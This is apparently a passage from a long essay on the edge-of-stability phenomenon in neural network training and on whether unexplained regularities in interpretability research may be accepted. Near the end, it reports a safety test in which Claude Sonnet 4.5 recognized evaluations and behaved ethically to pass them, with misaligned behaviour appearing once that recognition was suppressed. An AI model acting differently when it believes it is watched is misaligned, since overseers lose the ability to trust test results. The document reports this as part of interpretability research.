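| 100 | −1 | The weight jumps back and forth at a constant distance |
| 105 | −1.1 | The weight overshoots by more each time |

The curvature limit for stable training is 2 divided by the step size, which gives a limit of 100 here. At a curvature of 105, the error is 117 times as large after 50 steps and should keep growing indefinitely.

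A real network has many weights, and its loss curves more in some directions than in others. The Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, describes this curvature. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures along its eigenvectors. As long as the curvature stays constant, the error along each eigenvector shrinks or grows independently of the others. The largest eigenvalue is called the sharpness. If the sharpness exceeds the limit, the error along the corresponding eigenvector grows even if every other direction is stable. Classical theory therefore guarantees a falling loss only while the sharpness stays below the limit.

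### The edge of stability

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, measured the sharpness while training many kinds of network. The sharpness tended to rise as long as it was below the limit, a pattern they call progressive sharpening. In one image classifier, trained with extremely small steps, it rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Keeping that network below the limit throughout training would require a step size under 0.0009.

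With larger steps, the sharpness soon reaches the limit. The researchers tracked a small network trained with a step size of 0.01, which set the limit at 200. Once the sharpness crossed 200, the weights swung back and forth in the sharpest direction by growing amounts, as the simple calculation predicts. After about 215 steps the loss spiked, but training did not diverge. The loss soon began to fall again, with many short rises on the way. Across networks and tasks, the sharpness stopped rising when it reached the limit and stayed at or just above it, a state the researchers named the edge of stability.

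Two further experiments show that the limit determines where the sharpness settles. In one, the researchers reduced the step size during training, which raised the limit from 200 to 300. The sharpness immediately rose again and stopped at the new limit. In the other, they added momentum, which carries part of each step into the next and changes the limit. With a step size of 0.02 and a momentum of 0.9, for example, the limit is 190 for one common form of momentum and about 68 for another. In each run, the sharpness levelled off at the limit they had calculated for that method.

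The disturbance here is the steady upward pressure on the sharpness, and the shortfall is the amount by which the sharpness exceeds the limit. This amount was tiny with squared-error loss and somewhat larger with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. With cross-entropy, the sharpness also typically drops near the end of training. The researchers described this behaviour but could not explain what held the sharpness back.

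### Self-stabilization

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2023), in *Self-Stabilization*, explained this by how the curvature changes from place to place, which the simple calculation ignores. The loss resembles a valley that narrows further down, so moving along the valley floor lowers the loss but raises the sharpness.

Weights that swing across the valley are up on its walls, where the loss is higher than on the floor by

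½ × sharpness × displacement²

At the same displacement, the wall is lower where the valley is wider. For weights on the wall, the downhill direction therefore points partly back towards the wider part, where the sharpness is lower. This push depends on the square of the displacement, so it is the same on both walls and does not cancel as the weights swing from side to side. In a Taylor expansion, which approximates the loss by successive powers of the displacement, the push comes from the cubic term, so standard analyses, which stop at the quadratic term, leave it out.

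Damian and colleagues reduce the process to two quantities. The displacement in the sharpest direction is x, and the amount by which the sharpness exceeds the limit is y. Each step changes them approximately as follows:

next x = −(1 + step size × y) × x

next y = y + step size × (α − β × x² / 2)

The constant α measures how strongly ordinary descent raises the sharpness, and β, the squared length of the sharpness's gradient, measures how strongly the swings lower it. The first equation agrees with the earlier calculation. At a step size of 0.02 and a sharpness of 105, y is 5 and the factor is −1.1.

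Together, the equations produce a cycle with four stages:

1. While the swings are small, α dominates and the sharpness rises past the limit.
2. Above the limit, each swing is larger than the last.
3. Once the swings are larger than √(2α/β), they lower the sharpness faster than ordinary descent raises it.
4. When the sharpness has fallen below the limit, the swings shrink, and the cycle starts again.

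With invented values of α = 8 and β = 40,000 and a step size of 0.02, a smooth version of the equations gives the following cycle:

| Point in the cycle | Sharpness | Size of the swing | Change in sharpness per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest swing | 100 | 0.005 | +0.15 |
| Highest sharpness | 103.8 | 0.020 | 0 |
| Largest swing | 100 | 0.041 | −0.53 |
| Lowest sharpness | 96.2 | 0.020 | 0 |

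Damian and colleagues point out that a change of variables turns these equations into a standard predator-prey model, with the swings as predators and sharpness as prey. The swings grow when sharpness is high, reduce it, and then shrink.

The two quantities balance when the sharpness is exactly at the limit and the size of the swing is √(2α/β), or 0.02 in the example. The constants affect only the size of the swing, so very different networks settle at the same sharpness if they share a step size. The swings grow as long as the sharpness is above the limit, so the downward push on the sharpness builds until no excess is left. A response proportional to a disturbance, like that of the counterweights in language models, usually leaves part of it uncorrected.

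Damian and colleagues also proved, under certain conditions, that gradient descent stays close to the path it would take if the sharpness were not allowed to exceed the limit. Their predictions for the loss and sharpness matched those of real networks during training. However, the theory assumes that ordinary descent raises the sharpness, and it covers only the case in which a single direction has reached the limit.

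### Central flow

Several directions often reach the stability limit as training continues. The swings along these directions then affect one another, and the exact path of the weights becomes complicated and often chaotic. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) therefore describes the average path instead of each swing.

The displacement x keeps changing sign, so its average is zero, but the average of x² is not. This average is the variance of the swings, and it is the only trace they leave in the averaged motion:

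average motion = −step size × (gradient of the loss + ½ × variance × gradient of the sharpness)

The researchers found the variance by requiring the sharpness to stay at the limit. With one direction at the limit, only a variance of 2α/β achieves this. In the example it is 0.0004, the square of the balanced swing of 0.02. The resulting path, called the central flow, removes from each step the part that would raise the sharpness further. When several directions are at the limit, a matrix of variances and covariances replaces the single variance.

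The central flow predicts the path of the weights, how widely they swing in each direction and how the smoothed loss changes. It uses the step size and the derivatives of the loss, but no measurements of the swings. In one test, a small vision transformer reached the limit in one direction after about 2,900 steps and in a second after about 3,600. Later, when three directions were at the limit, the swings looked erratic, but the central flow accurately predicted their variance in each direction. Its predicted weights also stayed close to the real ones, while those from a standard smooth approximation that ignores the swings drifted far away.

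The central flow also explains how training can make progress while the loss keeps jumping up. At the average position, near the valley floor, the loss never rises. The swings add an extra amount to this loss that depends on their variance. In the example, that amount is ½ × 100 × 0.0004 = 0.02. Fluctuations in it can hide the steady progress at the average position.

These results do not independently explain why the sharpness stays at the limit, because the researchers used that fact to calculate the variance. The feedback that Damian and colleagues described explains why it does. The evidence for the central flow comes from its other predictions, which could have been wrong. These predictions become less accurate with very large steps and after large spikes in the loss, and small errors build up more often with cross-entropy than with squared error. The derivation is informal, so it does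 not show in advance when the predictions will hold.

### Overshoot and the three timescales

The central flow stops the sharpness exactly at the limit, but in real training the sharpness overshoots the limit and then oscillates around it with decreasing amplitude. Marion (2026), in *Edge Flow*, reproduces this behaviour with three linked equations that track the centre, direction and size of the swings in the weights. The centre moves according to the average of the gradients at the two ends of a swing, and the size grows or shrinks at a rate proportional to the distance between the sharpness and the limit. No equation requires the sharpness to stay at the limit, so its return there is a result of the model.

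The sharpness overshoots the limit because the swings that push it back take time to grow. They shrink to almost nothing while the sharpness is below the limit, so they are too small to push it back when it first crosses. If this is right, starting with larger swings should reduce the overshoot. Marion confirmed this in simulations of the model for a small network, where raising the minimum swing also reduced the accompanying spike in the loss and left later training unchanged. Marion suggests that adding a little noise in the sharpest direction could make large training runs more stable, but has not tested this.

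Calculating the path of the centre in finer steps also suppressed the spike, but the sharpness still returned to the limit. Marion concludes that the spike results from taking large steps through a sudden turn and is not essential to self-stabilization. The tests covered four network designs and two kinds of loss, all on small sets of images. The match was imperfect because the frequency of the model's oscillations depended on the minimum swing and on how finely Marion calculated the path.

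The central flow still lacked a clear statement of the conditions under which averaging is justified. Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, proposes one. Suppose that the loss has the form

loss = g + ε × h

Here g is a steep-sided valley with a flat floor, h adds a slope along the floor, and the small number ε makes that slope gentle. Three processes then run at very different speeds. The weights cross the valley at every step, the cycle of swings and sharpness takes on the order of 1/√ε steps, and the drift along the floor on the order of 1/ε. If ε is 0.0001, the cycle takes about a hundred steps and the drift about ten thousand. As ε approaches zero, the path of gradient descent approaches the central flow.

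Berthier calls these results conjectures with strong supporting evidence, because the method finds the limiting path without proving that training converges to it. The derivation also assumes that the limiting path never exceeds the stability limit. This assumption fails in some artificial examples, where the central flow makes the wrong prediction. Real losses may resemble steep valleys with gentle floors, but the argument does not show why neural networks would have such losses.

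### One function behind several models

By 2026 there were several smooth models of training at the edge. One of them, rod flow, treats two successive positions of the weights as the ends of a rod and follows its midpoint, length and direction. Marion had criticised the original version for failing when the sharpness first reached the limit. Its creators later corrected an error in it, in Regis and Chewi (2026), *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*. They also showed that rod flow and central flow both follow from one function of two positions, w and w′:

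loss at w + loss at w′ − (distance between w and w′)² / (2 × step size)

This function is the edge coupling, which Litman introduced in *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026). Gradient descent stands still at an ordinary minimum of the loss, and the edge coupling extends this idea to pairs of positions. Its critical points, where its slope is zero in every direction, are the places where gradient descent either stands still or alternates forever between two positions. The back-and-forth motion at the edge can therefore be treated as a kind of resting state.

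Regis and Chewi conclude that the models differ mainly in how much they average. Rod flow averages over the jump from one wall to the other but keeps the slower cycle in which the swings grow and shrink. Central flow averages over that cycle as well. Averaging the rod over a long enough period should therefore give the variances that central flow predicts.

They tested this on a small network with two directions at the limit. At any moment, the rod points in only one direction, while central flow includes swings in both. The researchers measured the distance between the two descriptions on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means, roughly, very different. The distance was 0.69 for a single step of rod flow and fell to 0.06 when they averaged over 250 steps, during which the rod had turned back and forth between the two directions. Central flow and rod flow thus describe the same process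 at different levels of detail and need not compete as explanations.

### Why the sharpness rises

All these models explain what happens once the sharpness reaches the limit, but none explains why it rises. The constant α comes from measurements of the network during training, and no theory predicts it from the network's design and data. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues wrote in 2021 that they did not know why the sharpness rises, and Cohen, Damian and colleagues still called the rise theoretically unexplained. We can understand the self-correction without knowing this cause, but our explanation of the sharpness over a whole training run is incomplete.

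*Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example* (2025) reports that sharpness rises more in deeper networks and with more training data. When networks are trained on random batches, it also rises more with larger batches. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues found that it rises less in wider networks and on easier tasks.

*Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) studies a model simple enough to solve exactly. In this model, the sharpness rises on average if the initial weights are small enough and falls if they are large. Noise that affects some outputs more than others also causes sharpening when training uses random batches, but this sharpening disappeared when the gradients were computed from the full data. The rise may therefore have several causes, and a solution for a simplified network does not show which matters most in a large one.

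Sharpness also follows a different pattern in adversarial training, which teaches a network to withstand small, deliberately misleading changes to its inputs. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) finds that sharpness first rises during such training, then oscillates while declining overall, instead of staying at a fixed level.

### Random batches and adaptive methods

Training on random batches, known as stochastic gradient descent or SGD, usually holds the sharpness below the limit, and smaller batches hold it lower. Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, extend self-stabilization to this case. Random differences between batches keep disturbing the weights in the sharpest direction, so the swings persist even when the sharpness is too low to sustain them. These swings continue to push the sharpness down, and the balance point moves below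 the limit by

gap = step size × β × noise / (4α)

The noise is the variance of the gradient in the sharpest direction. With the earlier values for α, β and the step size, noise of 0.2 gives a gap of 5, so the sharpness settles at about 95 instead of 100. Halving the batch size roughly doubles the noise and therefore the gap. Liao and colleagues report that the formula matched measurements on three types of image-recognition network.

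According to their analysis, the curvature of each batch's loss in the direction of that batch's gradient, averaged over batches, does settle at the original limit. A study that measured only the ordinary sharpness could therefore miss the regulation. The theory still assumes that ordinary training pushes the sharpness up and that only one direction is close to the limit.

Adaptive methods adjust the step size separately for each weight, so the stability limit depends on the curvature relative to those adjusted steps. Cohen, Damian and colleagues derived a central flow for one such method, RMSProp. Regis and Chewi added versions for Adam and AdamW, which combine adaptive steps with momentum, and their models followed the training of several networks. But these experiments used the full data at every step, while the theory of random batches covers plain SGD without adaptive steps. None of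 these theories yet covers random batches combined with adaptive methods, which much of practical training uses.

### An explanation without components

The quantities in these equations, such as α, β and the sharpness, describe how the loss depends on all the weights together. Because the equations don't refer to individual neurons, attention heads or layers, they can apply to both convolutional networks and transformers. For the same reason, they don't meet the usual criteria for a mechanistic explanation.

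The explanation nevertheless identifies causes and predicts the results of interventions. It predicts that cutting the step size will make the sharpness rise to a new level. It also predicts no correction when the loss is exactly quadratic, because the curvature is then the same everywhere, so β is zero and the swings cannot lower the sharpness. Gradient descent above the limit then diverges, as the simple calculation predicts. Like cutting a thermostat's wire, using a quadratic loss tests the explanation by removing something the correction depends on, although what it removes is a property of the loss instead of a part.

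The correction is a by-product of gradient descent on a loss whose curvature varies. The sharpness controls the growth of the swings, and the swings in turn change the sharpness. Training at the edge therefore has a real feedback loop, as a thermostat does, but like a marble in a bowl it has no separate sensor or regulator.

Self-stabilization also affects what a network learns. In *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) trained a network to distinguish cars from trucks. When it reached the edge, they kept training one copy at the same step size and another at half that size. Halving the step size doubled the limit on sharpness, so the second copy was below the edge until its sharpness rose to the new limit. To allow for the smaller steps, they compared the copies after equal training time (number of steps times step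 size).

The copy that stayed at the edge learned unusual and mislabelled images faster, but typical images and those near the boundary between the classes more slowly. The averaged equations suggest that this is because the push towards lower sharpness helps a group of images only if lowering the sharpness also lowers the loss on that group. The researchers had created the unusual images by shifting them all in the same direction, away from the other class. When they instead shifted each image equally far in a random direction, the advantage largely disappeared. The effect also weakened in tasks with more classes.

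During this training, the sharpest direction was at first closely aligned with the gradient of the unusual images, then turned towards that of the images near the class boundary. A list of the weights that contribute most to the swings would therefore soon be out of date. Kwag and colleagues did find signs that the unusual images strengthened the same few neurons, which may help to explain which components the sharpness comes from. But the explanation of how training limits the sharpness would be the same if different neurons were involved.

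## Whether an unexplained regularity may be accepted

For about two years, researchers could predict where the sharpness would settle during training without knowing what held it there. Most of the other regularities are still at least partly unexplained. Whether researchers may leave them that way depends on what it means to accept a regularity.

### Three kinds of acceptance

Someone who accepts an unexplained regularity may be doing any of three things:

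- relying on it, which means using it to predict what will happen
- ending the search for its mechanism
- denying that it has a mechanism

Relying on an unexplained regularity requires a record of correct predictions under similar conditions. Doctors relied on aspirin for some seventy years before the pharmacologist John Vane showed in 1971 that it blocks the production of prostaglandins, substances involved in pain and inflammation. It can be sensible to stop looking for a mechanism because of the time and money involved, even if the mechanism exists. Claiming that no mechanism exists requires separate evidence.

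Evidence that a regularity is reliable is not evidence that it has no mechanism. Before researchers discovered how aspirin works in 1971, every headache it relieved was a reason to take it. Those successes didn't suggest that aspirin had no mechanism, because the pills would have worked just as often if there was one that nobody had found.

A failed search is evidence that no mechanism exists, but only to the extent that the search was likely to find one if it did. Suppose a researcher is 90% sure that a mechanism exists, and that her search has a 30% chance of finding it if it does. If the search fails, she should still be 86% sure. If the search had a 95% chance of success, she should be only 31% sure after it fails. Searches inside neural networks are usually closer to the first case, because each covers only one type of component or one list of SAE latents.

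In published work, researchers often stop short of denying that a mechanism exists. Rushing and Nanda judged that self-repair probably has no single mechanism, which is compatible with several mechanisms working together. Ahmad and colleagues later challenged that judgement.

### Vitalism and natural piety

Biology has a close precedent. In 1891 the German embryologist Hans Driesch shook two-cell sea urchin embryos apart. He expected each cell to grow into half a larva, but many grew into smaller but complete larvae. In *The Science and Philosophy of the Organism* (1908), he argued that no machine could do this, because cutting a machine in two does not produce two whole machines. He concluded that a non-mechanical agent, which he called entelechy, directs the development of living things.

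Driesch's observation was sound, and other biologists could rely on it. His argument failed because he had considered too few kinds of mechanism. Each cell carries a full set of genes, and cells adjust their development to chemical signals from their neighbours, so a separated cell can still have what it needs to form a whole animal.

The British philosopher Samuel Alexander denied that a mechanism explains new qualities such as life and mind, but he did not propose an agent to explain them either. In *Space, Time, and Deity* (1920), he held that these qualities emerge when matter reaches a certain complexity. He wrote that investigators must accept with "natural piety" that a certain arrangement of matter has a certain quality, because this fact has no explanation.

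Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, attacks vitalism in his essay *Mysterious Answers to Mysterious Questions*, on the site Read the Sequences. His main target is the physicist Lord Kelvin, who held that the influence of life on matter was infinitely beyond the reach of science. Yudkowsky replies that ignorance is a fact about the observer's state of mind, so no phenomenon is mysterious in itself. He also points out that a vital force explains a moving hand equally well whatever the hand does, so it cannot be used to predict, for example, whether the hand will give off heat or absorb it.

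This refutes Driesch's inference from "nobody understands this" to "this is beyond understanding". It also rules out treating a name as an explanation. "Self-repair" is a useful name for what happens after an ablation, but saying that a model recovered because of self-repair does not explain the recovery.

However, Yudkowsky's objection does not show that every regularity has a mechanism. Alexander could reply that his emergent qualities are no more mysterious than the basic laws of physics, which also have no known mechanism beneath them. The objection also does not show that people could find or understand a mechanism if there was one. And it is not a reason to avoid relying on an unexplained regularity, because someone can take aspirin for a headache without believing anything about why it works.

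### The no-coincidence principle

Mathematics offers a stronger reason to expect an explanation. The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed that every apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on AI safety, builds on this idea in *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025).

For example, mathematicians believe that each digit from 0 to 9 makes up 10% of the digits of π in the long run, though nobody has proved it. If the digit 3 made up 11% instead, they would expect to find a reason, even if it fell short of a proof. Prime numbers do show a bias of this kind. In a certain sense, primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are more common than those that leave a remainder of 1. Mathematicians can explain this informally, but the only proof depends on strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis,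 which is itself unproven.

The principle is too vague to prove or refute, because it does not define "outrageous" or "reason". ARC therefore proposes a precise version for circuits, which are arrangements of simple gates that turn one string of zeros and ones into another. In a reversible circuit, every gate maps different inputs to different outputs, so the whole circuit does too.

The conjecture concerns reversible circuits that map 3n bits to 3n bits. A circuit has property P if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. A circuit without any special structure is very unlikely to have this property. If n is 10, just over a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit shuffled its inputs at random, each of these would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that ends in ten zeros, so about 1,024 should do so. The probability that none does is about 1 in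 10⁴⁴⁵.

Some circuits have the property for an obvious reason. A circuit that flips every bit turns an input ending in zeros into an output ending in ones. The conjecture is that there is always some such reason, and that a computer can check it quickly. In full, it states that there is a checking program V with the following features:

- V receives a reversible circuit C and a string of bits, which serves as the explanation. V runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time is at most some fixed power of the size of its input.
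- For every circuit C that has property P, there is a string that makes V accept. The length of this string is at most some fixed power of the size of C.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no string makes V accept.

The last two conditions are meaningful only together, because a program could meet the first of them by accepting everything and the second by rejecting everything.

ARC chose this property after simpler ones failed. The first version concerned circuits whose single output bit is always 1. But a program could check this fairly well without any explanation, by running the circuit on a few random inputs. Some common kinds of random circuit also usually give the same output for every input, so the property was not surprising.

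### Why 99% and not 100%

If the conjecture required 100%, meaning that V never accepts a circuit that lacks property P, every accepted string would be a proof. This stricter conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most experts believe to be false.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. In coNP, every "no" has such a proof. Whether a circuit has property P is a coNP problem, because a single input that ends in n zeros and gives an output that ends in n zeros proves that the answer is "no". Proving a "yes" seems much harder, because the proof must cover every input that ends in n zeros.

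The question is also at least as hard as any other in coNP. ARC starts with an ordinary circuit that reads a string x of n bits and outputs 0 or 1. It then builds a reversible circuit that reads x and two further strings, y and z, of the same length. The new circuit never changes x or y. It flips every bit of z when the original circuit outputs 0 for x, and leaves z unchanged when the original outputs 1. The new circuit therefore has property P exactly when the original circuit never outputs 1. (ARC's footnote states this the wrong way round.) Short proofs of property P would thus give short proofs that a circuit never outputs 1, and therefore short proofs for every problem in coNP.

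The 99% version allows V to accept some circuits that lack the property, and ARC gives an example in which this is unavoidable. Suppose a circuit leaves the first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n without any pattern. Far fewer inputs could then break property P, and on average one of them will, so about 37% of such circuits have the property by luck. V must accept all of these, and the only available explanation is that the first n bits are unchanged. The same explanation applies to the other 63%, so V will accept at least some of those as well.

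An explanation in ARC's sense is therefore weaker than a proof. It shows that the property is unsurprising given the circuit's structure, but not that the circuit must have it.

### Surprise accounting

ARC proposes a way of measuring how much an explanation explains in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*. It measures surprise in bits, where one bit is the surprise of a single fair coin toss:

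total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

Suppose a coin lands heads 20 times in a row. If the coin is fair, the surprise is 20 bits. If one coin in 1,024 has two heads, assuming that this is one of them adds 10 bits of surprise, as much as ten heads in a row. The 20 heads are then certain, so the total falls to 10 bits. After only three heads, the same explanation would add 10 bits to remove 3, and chance would be the better account. Weak regularities may therefore not need a mechanism.

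ARC's example is a circuit with eight inputs that outputs TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of input values. Its upper and lower halves read the same eight inputs, and a final gate combines their results.

| What the explanation points out | Cost of the explanation | Remaining surprise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
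| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Every AND gate in one half also matches an OR gate in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The first improvement occurs because an OR gate outputs TRUE for three of its four possible inputs. Together, the patterns in the last two rows mean that the lower half always gives the opposite result to the upper half. One of the two results is therefore always TRUE, so the final gate outputs TRUE.

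The table also shows why slow progress is poor evidence for denial. Noticing the pattern of NOT gates reduced the total by only 0.08 bits, even though the complete explanation needed it. A researcher who gave up at that point would have missed the much larger gain from the next step.

Surprise accounting also suggests when to stop searching for an explanation. ARC compares the total surprise of an explanation with the amount of optimization that produced the phenomenon. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. For a network that has memorized a list of facts, a lookup table may be the best explanation available. For a cryptographic hash function, whose output is designed to look random, ARC expects no explanation to do better than treating the output as random.

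The results depend on which alternatives are counted as possible. Specifying the OR gate takes one bit only if an AND gate was the only alternative and equally likely. There is no agreed list of alternatives for the parts of a trained network. The principle is still useful for comparing explanations of self-repair. An explanation that measures a separate slope for each component needs bits to specify every slope, whereas one that predicted the slopes from the weights would not.

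ARC measures surprise because it considers full proofs unrealistic for large networks. A proof has to account for every way the parts might interact. In its heuristic explanations, ARC instead assumes that the parts do not interact in any special way until someone points out that they do. ARC gives the example of an image-recognition network in which an early curve-detecting neuron feeds into a later one. A proof would have to rule out another neuron that cancels the signal, while a heuristic explanation assumes there is none.

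In language models, this assumption would often be wrong at first, because copy-suppression heads and some late MLP neurons oppose what earlier components write. An explanation that initially left them out would overestimate the earlier components' influence on the output, and researchers would have to revise it after finding the opposition. ARC accepts this, since it treats every heuristic explanation as open to revision.

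### Limits of the principle

Even if the conjecture is true, it may not justify the broader principle. The strings that V accepts need not describe anything people would recognize as a reason, and ARC admits that the conjecture could be true in this unsatisfying way. ARC also thinks that the conjecture, if true, would probably be impossible to prove from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out a circuit that has the property by chance. The support for the conjecture is therefore mainly an intuition, which ARC reports that only some researchers share.

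The principle also applies only to outrageous coincidences. The plateaus around natural activations clearly need some explanation, since they are absent in untrained models. It is less clear that a modest average repair after removing one head is surprising enough, because nobody has calculated how often such repair would occur by chance in a network of the same kind.

The reason for a network's behaviour may also lie partly outside the network. A language model completes "Isaac" with "Newton" because the two words often appear together in its training text. Researchers can find out how the model stores this association, but its weights do not contain the history that made Newton famous. Researchers explaining a trained network eventually have to take some facts about the data as given, and no one has a clear rule for deciding which ones.

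A regularity may also have an explanation that is too long for anyone to grasp. The conjecture only requires the explanation to be no longer than a fixed power of the circuit's size, though ARC suspects that one about as long as the circuit would be enough. For a network with 7 billion parameters, even an explanation with one item per parameter would take over 220 years to read at one item per second. A short explanation that is easy to check may still be very hard to find.

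ARC does not regard this as a defeat, because it does not need people to understand its explanations. It wants computers to use them to notice when a network produces a familiar output for an unfamiliar reason, and to estimate the risk of failures too rare to appear in testing. If this worked, people could rely on a mechanism that nobody understands. The no-coincidence principle is therefore a good argument against denying that an explanation exists, but it offers little guidance on how long people should keep searching for one they can follow.

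### Explanations that people can understand

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, address the search for human understanding directly. They argue that a mechanistic explanation of a neural network must meet four conditions:

- It concerns the network itself, and not the larger system that uses the network.
- It refers to things that really exist in the network, and not to convenient fictions.
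- It follows the causes step by step from input to output, without gaps.
- Experiments could prove it wrong.

They also expect an explanation to predict the output correctly, and each of its intermediate steps to match what the network computes at that stage.

These conditions limit what such explanations can cover. A language model only assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, and a separate procedure chooses one and feeds it back to the model. When a steered model writes "Wait, I made a mistake!" and returns to the question, the recovery depends on this loop, so an account of the network alone would explain only part of it.

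The right amount of detail also depends on what the explanation is for. Ayonrinde and Jaburi endorse the view that one can interpret a network only at a chosen level of precision. Someone who wants to steer a model roughly may need much less detail than someone who has to guarantee its safety.

The most serious limit would be alien concepts, Ayonrinde and Jaburi's term for concepts that a network uses in its computations but that people could never understand, even with good explanations and plenty of time. They think mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if most of a network's important behaviour does not depend on such concepts. They call this assumption Explanatory Optimism and say they offer no argument for it. If it were refuted, they would want researchers to consider changing direction.

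Kästner and Crook offer a strong reply to this worry. Scientists regularly form new concepts when the old ones do not fit, and biologists have learned to describe many systems that were once completely unfamiliar. The lack of a suitable concept today therefore does not prove that people could never form one. But this reply supports continuing the search more than it supports expecting success, because the history of biology includes only the concepts that people managed to form.

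### Networks as emergent orders

The policy writer Dean Ball is more doubtful. In *On AI "Black Boxes"*, published on Hyperdimensional, he describes neural networks as emergent orders, which arise from human action but not human design. Markets are his original example. Such systems develop through a long search for whatever works, which does not favour arrangements that people can understand.

Ball supports this with an idea from the scientist Stephen Wolfram. A process is computationally irreducible if predicting its result takes as much work as carrying out all of its steps. Even someone who knew every rule and number in the system would have no shortcut. Wolfram expects machine learning to exploit such processes. If he is right, people could trace each step of a network's computation and see that it works, without finding any higher-level explanation of why.

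Ball finds interpretability research among the most interesting work in AI. He expects engineers to make networks fairly predictable, perhaps very predictable, and objects mainly to laws that would demand perfect explanations. He argues for relying on networks without fully explaining them, and he believes that some of what they do has no explanation that would satisfy human reason.

This argument is weak because a system can be irreducible in detail and still have simple regularities with simple explanations. For example, at the edge of stability, the exact path of the weights is often chaotic, yet a short set of equations explains why the sharpness stays near its limit. Irreducibility would rule out a shortcut to every detail of a network's behaviour, but researchers would still need to examine each regularity separately. Kästner and Crook add that patterns may involve many parameters and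 recur throughout the network, which leaves much less to explain.

Ball also cites Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, who suggests that most of a network's features could be too rare for current methods to detect. This may well be true, but a limit on what researchers can detect does not show that the undetected features work without a mechanism.

### Explanation from the top down

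In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott want researchers to shift their effort away from mechanisms. They compare neural networks to the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracking individual molecules. They recommend starting with patterns of activity across many neurons, which researchers can identify and change without knowing what each neuron does.

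One of their arguments is that a short summary of an advanced model would have to leave out the unusual cases, which is where many of the risks lie. The model's weights fill terabytes, whereas a person can take in perhaps a paragraph at a time. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, the model could presumably be much smaller.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to a poor track record. In 2021, researchers found that a neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but on a different dataset it responded most strongly to another kind. In 2023, researchers at DeepMind spent months identifying the components that the 70-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla used for one task. When they slightly changed the task's format, those components performed worse, so the explanation was only partial.

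The argument from size is strongest against explaining a whole model and weaker against explaining a single regularity, as the short account of copy suppression in GPT-2 small does. But that account leaves out nearly a quarter of the effect of the attention head responsible, and the missing part could include the unusual cases that matter most.

The failures in BERT and Chinchilla are not evidence for working from the top down either. In both, a pattern found in one set of data failed to hold in another, and this can happen just as easily to a pattern of activity across many neurons. Such a pattern may even be harder to correct, because without an account of the parts, researchers have less basis for predicting where it will fail.

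Hendrycks and Hiscott also note that models often behave much the same after losing entire layers. They take this as evidence that a network's organization matters more than its individual components. Self-repair research partly supports them, since it shows that the effect of removing a component depends on how the other components respond. But researchers learned this by studying components, and a mechanistic explanation is supposed to describe how a network is organized, including how its parts interact.

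### Pragmatic interpretability

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) makes a less sweeping case for partial explanation. It announces that the company's interpretability team has given up the goal of fully reverse-engineering networks and now chooses problems that matter for AI safety, measuring its progress on concrete test tasks. It lists self-repair among the obstacles to complete reverse-engineering, because self-repair prevents researchers from getting clean information by interfering with a model.

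The team's main example is a safety test of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic found that the rate of misaligned behaviour in its existing tests had fallen to 0%. However, the model had become better at recognizing tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When researchers subtracted a vector associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They understood very little about how the model recognized tests, and a vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts worked best.

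Google DeepMind describes complete reverse-engineering as one bet among several, and ends its own search because it expects to achieve more in other ways. The arguments against denying that mechanisms exist do not count against this decision, because Google DeepMind does not claim that mechanisms are absent or that others should stop looking for them.

The example does show that a result can be hard to interpret without a known mechanism. The rise to 8% could mean that the vector removed the model's awareness of being tested and revealed how it would otherwise behave. But the vector could also have caused some of the bad behaviour. Google DeepMind acknowledges that ruling out such side effects is a central difficulty. Knowing how the model recognizes tests, and what else the vector changes, would help to separate these possibilities.

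Leo Gao makes a related argument in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which defends the goal of fully understanding networks. He argues that knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is really going on. He also believes reports of the approach's failure are exaggerated, because researchers keep finding simpler circuits that match their networks more faithfully.

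The forum post *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects to measuring progress by test tasks. It argues that studying a model's internals takes extra work, yet the results must compete with those of simpler methods that ignore the internals. The research that survives is therefore whatever scores well, whether or not it improves understanding. Google DeepMind answers that a task can itself test understanding. For example, a researcher could use a proposed mechanism to predict which small change to a prompt will stop a behaviour, then try that change.

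### What reliance requires

One can accept all of these arguments and still rely on an unexplained regularity, but the failures they describe suggest three conditions for doing so. Anyone who relies on it should state the range in which it has held, test it outside that range, and know of a sign that would show it is failing.

Suppose a company wants to make a language model smaller by deleting attention heads. Its engineers have found that the model still answers correctly when they remove any single head, and they want to rely on this. They should state the conditions they tested, including the model, the kind of text, the number of heads removed at once and what replaced each head's output. "The model tolerates the loss of a head" leaves out these conditions, and someone could easily take it to cover the removal of ten heads.

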